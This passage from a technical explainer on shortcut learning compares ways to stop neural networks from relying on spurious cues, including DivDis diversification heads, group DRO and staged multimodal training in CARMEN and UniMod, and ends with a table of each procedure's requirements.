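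An exact match that is not one-to-one can be easier to expose. In the stars and moons pictures, each class appeared in two corners. Suppose the training part contains only stars at the top right and moons at the top left, and the test part contains only stars at the bottom left and moons at the bottom right. A network that learns "right means star" gets every test picture wrong. The developers would notice this, but group DRO could not correct the problem, because a rule that uses all four corners fits both parts perfectly.

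### Learning several rules and choosing one

When the cue and the target match exactly, nothing in the training data distinguishes the intended rule from others that fit, but a network can learn more than one candidate. Benoit and colleagues describe this as the idea behind diversification methods, which look for several rules that fit the training data in the hope that one of them works on other data.

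Lee and colleagues developed one such method, DivDis. Their network has a shared body and usually two output parts, called heads. Both heads learn to give the right answers on the training data. The network also trains on unlabelled examples that combine the cue and the intended feature in new ways, and it learns to make the heads' predictions on these examples statistically independent.

Independence is a better aim than maximum disagreement. If one head predicts "cow" whenever the other predicts "camel", they always disagree, but both may be using the background. Each head's prediction reveals the other's, so their mutual information is 1 bit if the two classes are predicted equally often. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, and the animal and background vary independently, the heads agree half the time and their mutual information is zero. Another term in the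 loss keeps each head from making the same prediction for nearly all the unlabelled examples.

The developers then choose a head, either by labeling a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most or by looking at which part of the picture each head responds to. The second option needs no new labels, but it needs a person who knows which part should matter.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the joined pictures in which a digit and a vehicle match exactly, with the vehicle as the intended cue. When the digits and vehicles varied independently, Just Train Twice and group DRO did no better than guessing (50%), while DivDis scored over 75%. One label was enough to find the better head. On a version of Waterbirds with an exact match between bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% in the worst group. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and applying the same selection step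 to them raised this only to 36.0%, because ordinary networks tend to learn the same shortcut.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) also reports that its method of training models to disagree can handle complete correlations on which earlier methods did no better than ordinary training.

These methods work because the unlabelled examples contain information that the training set lacks. If all the unlabelled cows also stood on grass and all the camels on sand, a head that used the animal and one that used the background would give the same answers, and training would not push the network to learn both. If the match were reversed, with all the cows on sand and all the camels on grass, the two heads would always give opposite answers, which DivDis penalises. DivDis works best when the background does not predict the animal in the unlabelled data.

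The intended rule may also be missing from the candidates. If colour, size and shape all match the class and shape is the intended rule, two heads might learn colour and size instead. DivDis also does worse than other methods in some cases where exceptions are available. On the standard blond-hair data, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which was tuned with cue labels.

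### Learning each modality before combining them

Developers can also divide the training into stages without changing the data. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with CARMEN, a network for recordings from hospital monitors. CARMEN learns by filling in hidden stretches of signals such as blood pressure, airflow and the heart's electrical activity. Many of these signals follow the heartbeat, so the network might use the timing of one signal to reconstruct another before it has learned the second signal's characteristic shape.

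In the first stage, CARMEN can use only the signal it is reconstructing. In the second, it can also use the patient's other signals, and it learns to predict one signal from another. It also continues the first stage's training tasks so that it retains what it learned about each signal.

The second stage reduced the error in estimating how the pulse varies with breathing by 8.6%. It slightly improved the detection of irregular heart rhythms and the prediction of low blood pressure, made no difference for atrial fibrillation, and slightly worsened predictions about exhaled carbon dioxide. The finished network was compared with the same network after the first stage, so the gains may come from combining the signals or simply from training for longer. Without a comparison with a network trained on all the signals from the start, we can't tell whether learning the signals separately first prevented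 a shortcut.

The two-cue model of robot training gives some theoretical support for such stages. Training on the visual cue alone raises its weight to 1, and training on the instruction alone does the same for the instruction. When both inputs return, the output is twice the right size. If the visual weight changes four times as fast, it falls by 0.8 to 0.2, while the instruction's weight falls by 0.2 to 0.8. The conflict loss is then 0.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary training. But Lin and colleagues showed that single-modality stages can permanently damage a network's ability to combine the two modalities, an effect this model leaves out.

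*UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate stages. It trains a network to diagnose patients from a medical image and a written report together, and also from each alone. After ordinary fine-tuning on chest X-rays, the network had an AUC of 0.91 with text alone and 0.33 with images alone, where guessing gives 0.5. UniMod reduced this gap from 0.58 to 0.06.

Its AUC with both inputs was 0.966, but a network trained only on text reached 0.961, so learning to read the X-rays added little when a report was available. Requiring separate diagnoses may also matter less than this comparison suggests, because UniMod has other terms that bring the image and text representations closer together. When Gu and colleagues kept those terms but replaced the separate diagnoses with a method that balances the modalities' gradients, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.849.

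### What each procedure requires

| Procedure | Requirements | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-pairing | A known cue, and correct targets for the new pairs | Little if labels are arbitrary, otherwise new recordings | Cues that still match after re-pairing |
| Dividing the examples | Some examples that break the match | Two training runs for Just Train Twice, often dozens for a learned split | Exact matches, and confusion with labelling errors |
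| Dividing the predictor | Unlabelled examples that break the match, and a way to choose a head | About twice the computation per training step | The intended rule may not be among the heads |
| Dividing the training | Inputs that developers can separate | An extra stage, or extra predictions | Shortcuts within one modality, and no evidence about which input should decide |

When the cue and the target match exactly, procedures differ most importantly in whether they add information. Re-pairing and DivDis both add new combinations of features, but re-pairing supplies their targets, while DivDis supplies very few. Dividing the examples only rearranges the existing data. Training in stages, like masking, can change which rule a network learns, but the data still fit both rules equally well.

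The work these methods require can differ greatly even for the same problem. At the four tables, 12 of the 16 combinations of table and instruction are missing. Re-pairing the data to teach a robot would require new demonstrations of those 12. If a network only had to name the object, a computer could produce them by joining existing photographs with existing instructions. DivDis could use these combinations without targets, and one labelled example would be enough to choose between a head that used the cloth and one that used the instruction. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis only on classification, so it is unknown whether heads that produce robot movements would separate as cleanly.
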